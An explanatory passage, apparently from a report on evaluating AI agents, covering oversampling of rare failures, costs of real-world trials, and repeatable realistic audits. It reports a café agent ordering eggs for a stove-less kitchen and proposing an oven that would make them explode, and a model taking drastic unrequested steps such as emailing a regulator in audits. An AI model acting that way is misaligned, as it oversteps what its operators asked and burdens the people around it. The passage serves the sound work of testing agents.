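Testers can detect rarer failures by oversampling dangerous situations and then correcting for how often those situations occur in deployment. Suppose 1% of an agent's jobs involve deleting data, and it deletes the wrong thing in one of every 1,000 such jobs. Testing only those jobs would reveal the problem fairly quickly, and multiplying the failure rate by 1% gives the overall rate of one in 100,000 jobs. The estimate will still miss failures in situations the testers didn't think to include.

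Real trials are expensive. Between March 4 and June 22, 2026, Andon Labs' San Francisco store took in $17,194 from 512 sales and used $15,744 worth of tokens, according to Petersson's slides. Its bank balance fell from about $100,000 to $66,612, partly because of rent. Real trials also cause trouble for other people. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes an account of how the café's agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

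Real money is best spent testing the few frictions that changed the agents' ranking in the sandbox. These tests should have a cap on losses, a person who approves anything irreversible, and the agreement of the workers and suppliers involved. If the company only needs to choose an agent, it may also need fewer tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found across eight benchmarks that a reduced set of tasks preserved agents' rankings better than their scores.

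### Keeping a realistic test repeatable

Realism can make a test harder to repeat. A tool simulator that consults live websites may give different answers next month, and an auditor that adapts to each model no longer gives every model the same test. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiment, more realistic audits strayed further from their intended scenarios. GPT-5.5's score for worrying behavior fell, while the other three models' scores rose. Much of GPT-5.5's earlier score came from drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. The realistic audits no longer contained the blunt orders and unreachable managers that had provoked those steps.

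A developer can limit this problem by starting every model from the same points, as Lim and Neo did with their 100 cuts. In a simulated shop, the developer can also save the schedule of failures and late deliveries, so that the fortieth payment times out for every agent. An agent that makes fewer payments will still have fewer timeouts, but that difference comes from its own choices.
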